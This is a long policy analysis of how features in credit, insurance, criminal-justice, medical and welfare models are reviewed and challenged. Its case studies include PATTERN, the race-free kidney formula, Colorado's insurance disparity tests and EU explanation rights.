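Banks also review their models because a bad model can lose money, a concern that has little to do with discrimination. The main US guidance on this "model risk" was the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

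Both versions are built around "effective challenge", in which objective experts criticise a model and have enough influence to get it changed. The revision is looser in other ways:

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts as model risk | Adverse consequences, including financial loss, poor decisions and damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Validation | Generally by staff with no stake in the result | Rigour matters more than how the bank organises the work |
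| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model | "Adequate" |
| Banks it mainly concerns | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, according to size and use of models | Those with more than $30 billion in assets |

Under the 2011 version, reviewers were supposed to examine the evidence for a model's variables. A bank that followed it would also have had a list of its models, a file on each one and an independent reviewer, all of which a policy owner needs. Under the 2026 definition, a feature that unfairly excludes applicants is a model risk only if it could cost the bank money, for example through a lawsuit.

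The new definition of a model also leaves out fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. A rule that rejects everyone with a certain immigration status would probably fall outside the guidance, although it affects applicants more bluntly than most features in a credit score. The guidance doesn't cover generative AI either, but the agencies still expect banks to choose suitable controls for tools outside it.

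The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that failure to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly more cautious, saying that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. The agencies can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner can therefore no longer criticise a bank just for failing to check its model, but the agencies could still act if the bank lost heavily as a result.

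On the same day, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, which dealt with features more directly. There the OCC (1997) reported that examiners had found scoring models with characteristics that might be discriminatory or have a disparate impact, and told banks to make sure their models complied with fair-lending law.

### What is left to keep the work going?

The change in examinations matters more than the change in model-risk guidance, because participants named examinations as their main reason for doing the work. In *Fair Lending* (2025), the OCC announced that its examiners would no longer request or review a bank's own disparate-impact analysis. A national bank can still write a justification memo, but its examiner won't ask for it.

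Credit unions' federal supervisor made a similar change in September 2025, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. The Federal Reserve had not announced one when Laura Alix wrote about the first changes in *AI, Executive Order Raise New Questions for Fair Lending Compliance*. Cooley's *Key Fair Lending Updates From the Fed’s 2025 Interagency Webinar* reports that Federal Reserve staff said in December 2025 that examiners were still looking at pricing disparities and redlining, the practice of avoiding certain neighbourhoods.

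The red lists in fair-lending programmes have a good chance of surviving, because examiners still look for disparate treatment and lenders reviewed individual features mainly to prevent it. Disparate-impact tests and searches for alternatives have lost more of their purpose and will probably fare worse. One lawyer in Black and colleagues' study said that testing without a legal mandate could even create new legal risk.

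State enforcement gives lenders a reason to continue. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general. Its model used a "Cohort Default Rate", which *Disparate Impact Lives* (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes as an average rate of loan defaults associated with particular colleges. An applicant could therefore lose points because earlier students at the same college had failed to repay. The state alleged that the lender's practices put Black, Hispanic and noncitizen applicants at risk of unequal treatment.

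According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, Earnest must stop using the variable and a rule that rejected applicants based on immigration status, and must adopt written policies on its use of AI. In effect, a state official decided that the company could not use one feature, though through a settlement and without a court ruling on whether the feature was unlawful. In the settlement document, the office also alleged that Earnest had failed to guard against disparate outcomes, an allegation that would be hard for a lender to answer if it never tested its model.

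Other states may add to the pressure. Place (2026) reported in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that by early September 2026 California's legislature had passed a bill to let the state step up its enforcement of lending and housing discrimination law. In New Jersey, mortgage lenders complain in their lawsuit that the state's rule forces them to spend money testing their underwriting and pricing for uneven results. Their complaint is also a sign that a state rule can keep lenders testing. Romero reports that they also complain that lenders operating elsewhere may need a separate rulebook for New Jersey. A national lender could then have a feature on its green list in one state and its yellow list in another, unless it decided that applying the stricter list everywhere was cheaper.

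## How have public bodies revised their lists of permitted features?

Public bodies sometimes publish which features they have dropped and why, which lenders rarely do. The examples below are a US prison risk score, a formula for kidney function, insurance rules in two US states, and one Dutch city's checks on welfare applicants.

### A prison risk score and its critics

The First Step Act of 2018 lets many people in US federal prisons earn credits towards early release or a move to home confinement. A risk assessment tool called PATTERN affects how many credits they earn and how easily they can use them. It has two scales. One predicts whether someone will be arrested again or return to federal prison within three years of release, and the other predicts arrest for violence. Both sort people into minimum, low, medium and high risk.

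Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days, or 15 if they stay at minimum or low risk. Those at medium or high risk must petition the warden before using their credits, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

The Attorney General approves the tool, with advice from an Independent Review Committee, and so acts as policy owner. The Department of Justice released a first version in July 2019 and received nearly 175 comments in 45 days. Eight organisations also spoke at listening sessions that September. *The First Step Act of 2018* (Department of Justice, 2020) explains what changed and why.

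The department removed two features: age at first arrest or conviction, and voluntary surrender (whether a person reported to prison instead of arriving in custody). It explained that such measures "might be associated with bias, especially racial bias". The changes reduced predictive accuracy by about 1%, which the department and the committee accepted to avoid actual or perceived bias. The department also added measures of time without a disciplinary offence and counted more prison programmes, to give people more ways to lower their scores.

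| AUC for general reoffending | July 2019 version | January 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Black men | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Hispanic men | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| White women | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Black women | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Hispanic women | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The department cited similar AUCs across groups as evidence that PATTERN was neutral. But a group's AUC only measures how well the score ranks people within that group. If the tool added 10 points to every Black man's score, the ranking among Black men and their AUC would stay the same, but many of them would move from low to medium risk.

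### Objections that the department rejected

Some critics objected to counting people as reoffenders if they returned to prison only for breaking the terms of their supervised release, because they thought this would exaggerate the risk that Black and Hispanic people would reoffend. The department checked 222,970 releases and found that 7.9% of White people, 7.3% of Black people and 7.5% of Hispanic people had returned only for such a violation. It therefore kept these violations in its definition of reoffending. The same table gives 13.8% for Asian and Native American people combined, which the department did not address in its conclusion.

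Others wanted the tool to predict convictions instead of arrests, since an arrest reflects police decisions as well as a person's behaviour. The department replied that about half of the reconviction data was missing.

The department also kept PATTERN's separate scales for men and women, despite a claim that this raised constitutional problems. Men outnumbered women almost six to one in the data, and the department argued that a joint model would overstate women's risk. PATTERN therefore deliberately uses one protected attribute, sex.

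The most important feature that remained was criminal history. Its weight "inherently produces a racially disparate effect", according to one comment in a collection published by the Department of Justice. In the current version, criminal history can add up to 40 points to a man's general score, and the low-risk band ends at 39. A man with all 40 of those points and none for anything else would therefore be just inside the medium band. Among men released in the year to September 2019, 33% of White men and 12% of Black men were in the lowest category of criminal history.

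The department never explained why it accepted a racial difference that came through criminal history but not one that came through age at first arrest. It gave a single reason for both removals and didn't say how much either feature had contributed to the racial gap. Perhaps it kept criminal history because removing it would probably have reduced accuracy by far more than 1%. The department would have had to explain this in a policy card that gave a reason for each feature.

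### What the yearly reviews found

The First Step Act requires a yearly review of the tool, much like the re-approval step in the 2026 protocol. Reviewers must also check for unwarranted disparities between demographic groups.

The first review, in January 2021, found mistakes in how the developers had scored, coded and specified the risk factors. The Bureau of Prisons corrected the misprinted points, but the department postponed recalculating the weights until it had consulted the committee and others and obtained the Attorney General's approval. Weights based on faulty data therefore stayed in use until April 2022, when the department adopted the rebuilt tool, version 1.3. The National Institute of Corrections' *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79 for the new version.

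In its public comment, the American Civil Liberties Union argued that these problems build on one another, so nobody could settle whether PATTERN was fair until the department had also dealt with errors in the tool, the definition of reoffending and the choice of inputs.

The reviews also compared reoffending among people of different races who had the same score, a check that AUC can't replace. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) did this for 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019. The table shows how much more or less likely each group was to reoffend than White people with the same general score.

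| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 points | −7.9 points |
| Hispanic | −4.3 points | −4.4 points |
| Asian | −9.3 points | −9.9 points (not statistically significant) |
| Native American | +12.5 points | +11.1 points |

A negative figure means the score overstated the group's risk relative to White people. For Black men and women, the overstatement had grown since the previous review. The consultants also reran the analysis on the original 2019 data and found much the same pattern, so the problem already existed when the department called the tool neutral.

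Among men who did not reoffend within three years, the general scale had rated 41% of Black men and 19% of White men as medium or high risk. Some of this gap would probably have appeared even if a score had meant the same thing for every group, because 50% of the Black men and 43% of the White men in this cohort reoffended. But the difference in reoffending rates can't explain why the same score meant different things for different groups.

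A correction is hard to design. The violence scale has the opposite error, and Black men were 4.9 points more likely to be arrested for violence than White men with the same score. The department already uses separate scales for men and women, and separate scales by race could correct both errors. But two people of different races with identical records would then receive different scores.

In April 2022 the Attorney General changed the cut-offs on the general scales but not the role of any feature. Raising the boundary between low and medium risk let more people earn credits at the higher rate, and the National Institute of Justice reports that the change reduced the tool's racial impact. As in Plecko and Bareinboim's hiring example, the cut-off affected the group difference separately from the choice of features. NCJA's *DOJ Tweaks Risk Assessment Tool to Help Minority Prisoners* quotes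 the department as saying that version 1.3 would "neither exacerbate nor solve" the racial bias.

### A yearly review that takes longer than a year

The Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* lists PATTERN reviews from January 2021, December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024. In January 2026, the August 2024 review was still the latest, although GAO considered the yearly requirement met. The researchers were still studying whether they could use reconviction data instead of arrest data. A separate requirement to report to Congress on the First Step Act expired in 2025, and GAO recommended that Congress consider extending it.

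All four reviews covered people who had left prison before PATTERN came into use, and used scores reconstructed from their files. The next review was due to cover releases from October 2019 to September 2020, and would be the first to include people whom staff had scored with PATTERN. In September 2026 the Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced an office for the First Step Act. Its listed duties include calculating time credits, expanding programmes and monitoring compliance with the statute, but not revising PATTERN's features.

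Prisoners have tried to force changes through the courts. Frank Delorenzo, who was serving 112 months for conspiracy to commit robbery, had reduced his general score from 68 to 55, the lowest score in the high-risk band. He calculated that he could not get below medium risk before his release, even if he took every available programme. He argued that the First Step Act required a tool based on factors that prisoners can change.

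In *Delorenzo v. Nunley* (2025), Judge Ballou dismissed the case. He held that the Act requires the tool to include changeable factors but doesn't forbid fixed ones, and that it promises a meaningful opportunity to lower one's risk classification, not one's sentence.

The judge and the department disagree about which features are fixed. The department counts histories of violence and escape as changeable and age as fixed, while Ballou does the reverse. Both classifications have some logic, since points for past violence decrease over the years and people age. But a prisoner has little control over either his history or his age. Completing more than ten programmes takes 12 points off a man's general score, while being under 26 adds 35.

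### The race term in the kidney formula

Doctors once used the kind of racial adjustment that PATTERN avoids. To estimate how much blood a patient's kidneys filter, they measure the level of creatinine, a waste product, in a blood sample. The standard US formula from 2009 combined creatinine with age and sex, then multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. In the data behind the formula, Black participants had better kidney function on average than other participants with the same creatinine level, age and sex.

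The multiplier affected access to kidney transplants. In the United States, an adult who is not yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a kidney when the estimate falls to 20. With a result of 18 before the multiplier, a patient who is not Black qualifies, but a Black patient does not, because the formula raises the result to 20.9. The Black patient would have to wait until the unadjusted result fell to about 17.3. If it falls by 2 points a year, that takes around four more months, and the patient starts to build up waiting time about 16 months later than someone who qualified at 20.

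Students and doctors protested against the race term in the formula for estimating kidney function, and several hospitals dropped it on their own. In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology appointed a joint task force, which included patients. In September 2021 the task force recommended a new formula without race, along with wider use of cystatin C, a second blood marker. It argued that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for biological differences between individuals.

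Simply deleting the multiplier would have been a mistake. The team that developed the new formula compared each version with direct measurements of kidney function:

| Formula | Typical error for Black patients | Typical error for other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

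Refitting the formula roughly halved the error that deleting the race term would have caused for Black patients, but introduced a larger error for everyone else. The race-free formula is less equal on this measure, because the difference between the two groups' errors rose from 3.2 points under the old formula to 7.5 in the opposite direction. Its defenders can reply that the old error delayed care for a group that already had worse access to transplants. Under every version, at least 85% of estimates in both groups were within 30% of the measured value. Adding cystatin C improved accuracy and reduced the difference between groups, so this additional evidence helped more than either keeping or removing race.

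In July 2022, the national transplant network stopped hospitals from using race-based estimates to list patients. From January 2023, it gave transplant programmes a year to identify Black patients on their lists whose listing the old formula had delayed, and to apply for the waiting time they should have had. By March 2024, more than 14,000 patients had gained an average of about two years of waiting time, and roughly 2,800 of them had received a transplant.

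This is the most thorough correction in any of these cases, but it covered only people already on a waiting list. Patients whose doctors never referred them because their estimated kidney function looked healthy had no waiting time to correct. The correction also moved some patients behind others who gained time, since the number of kidneys stayed the same.

### California's list of rating factors

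California regulates car insurance through a list of permitted features. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, insurers must base prices mainly on a driver's safety record, then on miles driven each year, then on years of driving experience. The insurance commissioner can add other factors that have a substantial relationship to the risk of loss. Credit scores are not on the list, so car insurers can't use them.

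The law ranks the three mandatory factors in order of importance, so it regulates how much weight features carry as well as which ones are used. A permitted feature can still count for too much. None of the role assignments in the 2026 protocol sets an equivalent limit on weight.

Insurers could also use sex until January 2019, when a regulation by Commissioner Dave Jones removed it from the list, so drivers who differed only in sex were charged the same price. Jones argued that prices should depend on things within a driver's control. The result resembles that of *Test-Achats*, but the official who kept the list made this change without a court order.

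The principle of control doesn't fit the rest of the list well, though. Years of driving experience is closely tied to age, and a new driver can only wait for it to grow, just as the 23-year-old can only wait for a longer credit history. The commissioner couldn't remove driving experience because voters had made it mandatory.

Proposition 103 also gives outsiders unusually strong rights. Anyone can start or join a proceeding under it or challenge the commissioner's actions, and those who make a substantial contribution can recover their costs. A consumer group can therefore dispute an insurer's prices without finding a customer who has suffered discrimination.

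### Colorado's argument over control variables

Colorado started from the results of insurers' models instead of a list of features. A 2021 law forbids insurers to use external consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate. In September 2023 the state's insurance regulator drafted a yearly test for life insurers, which Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, summarise:

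1. The insurer chooses the outcomes to test, including approvals and premiums.
2. It estimates each applicant's race from their first name, surname and address.
3. It measures how the outcomes differ by estimated race after controlling for policy type, the amount insured, age, gender and tobacco use.
4. If a difference is statistically significant and exceeds a set size, the insurer tests individual variables to find which external data contributed.

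As in lenders' disparity tests, a feature's role depends on whether it is controlled for. Here, an insurer may charge one group more if the difference is due to smoking.

In June 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers proposed its own version. It would give insurers more choice of controls and outcomes, and would also control for the output of the insurer's model.

Suppose that Black applicants pay $10 a month more than White applicants on average (the figures are invented). Age and tobacco use account for $2 of the difference, a risk score built on credit data accounts for $7, and the data don't explain the remaining $1. The disparity is $8 under the regulator's draft but $1 under the industry's proposal, because the industry's test compares only applicants with the same risk score.

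Controlling for the score means accepting all its inputs as legitimate. The test can then show whether the insurer treats people with equal scores differently, but not whether the score itself discriminates, which is the problem a law about external data and models is supposed to address.

The insurers have a better argument against the short list of controls in the regulator's draft. The list omits medical history, so a price difference due to diagnosed illness would count towards the disparity, even though life insurers have an obvious reason to consider illness. Still, a disparity above the threshold would lead only to a closer look at the variables, so after a false alarm the insurer would have to do some analysis but would not automatically lose a feature. Adding medical history to the controls seems a better remedy than adding the whole score. Someone would then have to decide which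 health data count as medical history, since an insurer might want to include shopping data that predict illness.

Errors in the estimates of race can also make a gap in premiums look smaller than it is. Suppose the true average premium is $60 for Black applicants and $50 for White ones. If 20% of the people labeled Black are White, and 5% of those labeled White are Black, the measured averages are $58 and $50.50. The measured gap is then $7.50 instead of $10, so an insurer near the threshold could pass by mistake.

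Errors can also push the result the other way, because they depend on where people live. Xin and colleagues tested this on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race, matched to typical car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and sex. With controls, the difference in premiums looked larger for Black drivers and smaller for Asian drivers when race was estimated rather than stated. The premiums were standard quotes, not what each person paid, so the study is better evidence about the test than about discrimination in North Carolina. Its findings are a good reason to treat a result near the threshold as grounds for investigation.

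In 2026, Xin and colleagues still described Colorado's testing framework as a draft. New York's regulator took a looser approach in July 2024. It encourages insurers to assess disparities but lets them choose the method, and therefore their own controls.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to choose fair features for its Smart Check model before using it on anyone. The city wanted the model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation for mistakes or fraud. Dutch officials had reason to be careful because the national tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly through a risk model that used nationality.

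Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's previous benefits and assets. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they could stand in for ethnicity. In tests, the model still wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The city gave some training cases more weight and others less, which reduced the difference.

When the city then tried the model on real applications in 2023, the bias changed direction, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city ended the project that November. The city's proxy rulings were sensible, but they couldn't guarantee equal error rates before or after the reweighting.

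The city had also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. Members opposed the whole project and questioned whether the city should screen applicants for fraud in this way. Changing one of the 15 features wouldn't have answered that objection. The council had no veto, and the city went ahead with the pilot, which it later ended because of the results.

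Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit organisation, brings together commissions of experts who publish reasoned opinions on particular features. In a 2023 opinion on selecting welfare recipients for re-examination, one commission accepted profiling under strict conditions and explained which criteria were suitable. It also held that a criterion unacceptable for detecting fraud may be acceptable for finding people who need more help.

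An earlier commission advised against letting a company that offers delayed payment use the type of a customer's SIM card to predict non-payment, because the card type was probably a proxy for membership of vulnerable groups. These opinions come closer to written role assignments than anything Amsterdam or the US Justice Department produced, but they are only advice, and organisations can ignore them.

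### What started a review, and whom it helped

| Case | What prompted change | What outsiders could do | Earlier decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATTERN | Public comments, then errors and disparities found in reviews | Comment, or sue with little success so far | Later reassessments use the new version |
| Kidney formula | Protests within medicine | Press professional bodies to act | Network corrected waiting times |
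| California car insurance | A ballot measure, then a commissioner's regulation | Start or join a proceeding | New prices applied from then on |
| Colorado life insurance | A state law | Take part in consultation | No final test to apply |
| Smart Check | Poor results in a pilot | Advise the city | City stopped before wider use |

Scheduled reviews were good at finding problems with PATTERN but did not change its list of features. The department removed two features after public comment, and the same 15 have remained since January 2020, through four reviews. The reviewers could measure a disparity but could not remove a feature, so every feature stayed unless the Attorney General acted. Expiry dates might not have changed the list either, since an Attorney General under time pressure could have renewed every feature.

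Outsiders had the most influence when they could take a specific question to someone with the power to decide it. The kidney campaigners challenged a single term in a formula, and the transplant network could then change the listing rules for the whole country. Amsterdam's council raised a broader objection, but the city's procedure did not require anyone to resolve it.

The transplant network could correct earlier decisions partly because the calculation was simple. Hospitals had old creatinine results on file and could work out when each patient would have qualified without the race term. The network could then restore lost waiting time by changing a date in the patient's record. The Bureau normally reassesses people with PATTERN every 90 or 180 days, so a new version can help those still in prison, but it can't give back extra months that someone has already served.

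## How can an affected person challenge a feature's role?

In the invented lending case, the 23-year-old brought a role challenge by asking the board to change how the lender counts years of credit history for every applicant. Most organisations that let people dispute a model's decision offer only an individual appeal, in which a reviewer re-examines one person's case under the existing role assignments.

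Suppose she had made an individual appeal instead, and a loan officer had noticed that she had never missed a payment and approved her loan as an exception. The scorecard would still give older applicants up to 15 points more than anyone her age can have, and the lender would keep refusing other young people because of it. Her success might make a change less likely, because she would have little reason to pursue the matter. A lender that wanted to keep the feature could therefore make exceptions for the few people who complain.

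A loan applicant's appeal could fail even if her complaint about a feature is valid. A reviewer who checks only whether the lender recorded her history and added up her points correctly may find no error to fix. Individual appeals work better for correcting mistakes about a person, such as an account missing from a credit file, than for challenging a feature's role.

### What a role challenge needs

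To challenge a role, a person needs five things:

- **Notice.** She has to learn that the model used the feature, and roughly how.
- **The recorded reason.** Without the policy owner's reason and evidence, she has to guess what to rebut.
- **Standing.** The rules must let her, or somebody acting for her, ask for a change that affects other people.
- **A body able to change the role.** A reviewer who can only approve or refuse her loan can't do this.
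- **A remedy for earlier decisions.** People refused under the old role need a second look, much as the US transplant network gave patients back their lost waiting time.

The appeal step in the 2026 protocol gives an affected person only standing to challenge a feature's role and a body with the power to change it. Legislators have mostly worked on notice requirements.

### Which reasons does a refused applicant hear?

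Since 1976, US credit law has required lenders to give refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision in an adverse-action notice. The 2026 changes to Regulation B left this requirement in place. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses these notices to study what it means for an explanation to reflect a model accurately.

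The official commentary on Regulation B requires the lender to give reasons that describe factors it actually scored, without leaving out a principal one. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It could therefore tell the 23-year-old that her credit history was too short without mentioning that points accumulate for 20 years, the fact her challenge depended on.

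She might not hear even that much, because lenders may choose how they select the reasons. The commentary gives two example methods. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose that the notice names two reasons and that the scores are as follows (the figures are invented):

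| Factor | Her points | Average, applicants at or just above the pass mark | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of credit history | 5 | 7 | 13 |
| Savings | 4 | 10 | 11 |
| Income | 9 | 14 | 15 |

Compared with applicants at or just above the pass mark, she falls short by 6 points on savings, 5 on income and 2 on credit history, so the notice lists savings and income. Compared with all applicants, she falls short by 8 points on credit history, 7 on savings and 6 on income, so the notice lists credit history and savings. The model and her application are the same in both cases, but only the second notice lists credit history, the feature she would want to dispute.

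Complex models need more elaborate methods, because one factor's effect can depend on another. Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed and that the company later sought to patent. It is a proposal, and the bank may not use it. It works like this:

1. Group related features into factors that a notice can name. For example, several measures of credit history may form one factor.
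2. Choose a reference profile that the lender would approve.
3. Switch the factors one at a time from the reference profile's values to the applicant's, and record how much each switch changes the predicted risk of default.
4. Do this for every possible order of switching, and average each factor's effect. This average is called its Baseline Shapley value.
5. Name the factors with the largest averages.

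In an example from the paper, a short credit history and high utilization (using much of one's available credit) together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments raise the log-odds by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, whatever else is in the file. If the procedure switches credit history before utilization, the 4 is added only when it switches utilization, so utilization is assigned all of it. In the reverse order, credit history is assigned the 4. Averaging over the orders gives each feature 2.

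| Factor | Baseline Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improved |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries, although improving either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the utilization figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

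Ranking factors by the last column works in this example but fails in others. Suppose a model adds a single penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are bad. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes the penalty to neither factor. Shanklin and colleagues don't find a rule that works in every case, and ask lenders to justify their choice.

They argue for a reference profile close to the approval line, partly because a notice should show applicants where they fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers' illustration used a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor. A profile near the line makes sense for someone who wants to qualify next time, but it is less helpful for challenging a feature's role, since the challenge may concern a feature the applicant can't improve. In the invented table, the comparison near the line is the one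 that leaves out credit history. No method of picking a few reasons will reliably include the feature someone wants to dispute, so a published policy card would help challengers more than an improved notice.

Grouping features together can also hide individual ones. A lender that combined postcode with years at the current address could report the combined factor as "residence", though the rule that reasons must be accurate might forbid such a vague label.

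Explanation methods can also mislead. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, cites research in which developers deliberately manipulated two popular methods to hide discrimination. It also cites evidence that explanations are of lower quality for demographic minorities. If so, some of the people with the best grounds for a challenge get poorer information than others do.

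### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

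This rule can also apply to credit scoring, which once seemed exempt because one company calculates the score and another refuses the loan. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), a woman had asked a German credit agency for information about her score. The national court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the agency could deny having made any decision, and the bank could say it didn't know how the score worked.

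This matters for role challenges because the agency chooses the features. A bank that buys a score can reconsider one loan, but it can't remove a feature from the agency's model. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not an individual invokes it, so a regulator doesn't have to wait for a complaint.

The Court of Justice of the European Union later explained what a person can ask to know in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because her credit was too weak according to an automated assessment. The credit agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and gave her a score that suggested very good credit.

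The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet the requirement. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different.

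That kind of answer could be very useful to the 23-year-old. If the lender told her that she would have qualified with 12 years of credit history, she could see that nobody her age could have that much.

However, the company only has to explain how it used the data, not why it considers a feature acceptable. The right to contest also covers only the decision about one person. Other parts of the GDPR require personal data to be relevant and limited to what is necessary, and let data protection authorities order a company to stop a type of processing. A complaint could therefore get a feature removed for everyone. But the authority would apply data protection law, which doesn't address whether a feature is a legitimate mediator.

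Enforcement can also be very slow. An Austrian court ruled against the credit agency in October 2019, and that ruling became final. Vienna's city authorities then declined to enforce it, although the agency had supplied nothing further. The EU court clarified what the agency had to explain more than five years after the 2019 ruling, and the case then went back to Vienna.

These rights may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to EU digital law. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital-rights group EDRi, reports that a compromise draft among member states dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22. Liberties, another campaign group, warns that the Commission's proposals would make it harder for people to obtain the data companies hold on them. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that member states agreed their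 negotiating position in October 2026, while Parliament had not yet settled its own.

### Newer rights in the AI Act and credit law

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the organisation that uses a high-risk system, such as one for hiring or credit scoring. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken" (activeMind.legal, *Article 86*). The right also covers decisions that aren't solely automated, so an employer must still provide an explanation if a manager makes the final choice.

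But Article 86 contains no right to contest the decision or have it reviewed. The European Commission's *Article 86* adds that the right to an explanation applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so the GDPR governs many fully automated decisions.

It is also unclear when people can start to use the Article 86 right to an explanation. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but that legislators postponed the rules on classifying these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter but depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system. If someone asks an employer for an explanation in 2026, the employer might reply that no system counts as high-risk yet.

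The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which national laws were due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives credit applicants further rights when a lender's assessment involves automated processing. They can demand a clear explanation of the assessment's logic and its effect on the decision, give their own view and ask the lender to review the result. The directive also limits which features lenders may use. They must base the assessment on relevant financial and economic circumstances, and may not use sensitive data such as health records or information from social networks.

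This lets applicants dispute the feature. Someone a lender had marked down for having no telephone could argue that a telephone isn't a relevant financial circumstance. But the lender would then review its own decision on that one application, and could approve the loan while keeping the feature.

None of these laws requires an organisation to tell the applicant why it gave a feature its role. They compare as follows on the other needs:

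| Right | Notice | Who can act | Who could change the feature | Earlier decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Explanation on request, if the decision is solely automated | The person, or a non-profit on their behalf | Data protection authority or court | Compensation for people who claim it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Main elements of the decision, on request | The person | Nobody under this article | None |
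| Consumer Credit Directive | Logic of the assessment, on request | The applicant | The lender, which has to review only the one decision | The applicant's own |
| US adverse-action notice | Principal reasons | The applicant, who can sue under credit law | A court, if the practice is unlawful | Damages for people who sue |

### What appeal figures show about features

Few people use a right to appeal, at least in Medicare Advantage, where there is good data. Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans for people covered by Medicare, the US programme mainly for those aged 65 and over. Insurers often require a doctor to get approval before providing expensive care, and patients or doctors can appeal a refusal. Some insurers use AI to help review requests, but the data covers all requests, whether or not AI was used.

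*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF, reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the decisions appealed. That is roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, while about 3.6 million refusals were not appealed.

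People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the success rate of appeals, about four in five, can't be applied to all refusals. Insurers reversed about 9% of all refusals. The share that would fail on review could be anywhere from that 9%, if every unchallenged refusal was sound, to 98%, if none was. The figures alone can't narrow this range.

A reversal doesn't necessarily mean the first decision was unreasonable. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied on appeal. Reversal rates in 2024 ranged from 51% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene, and nobody can tell from these data how much of the difference comes from worse decisions and how much from missing paperwork.

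The review procedure may also affect the reversal rate. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers standard requests to the largest insurers in 2025, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those for 2024. Insurers reversed 67% of the refusals appealed in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in managed plans under Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to review the first appeal more carefully. This is modest evidence for giving role challenges an independent second stage as well.

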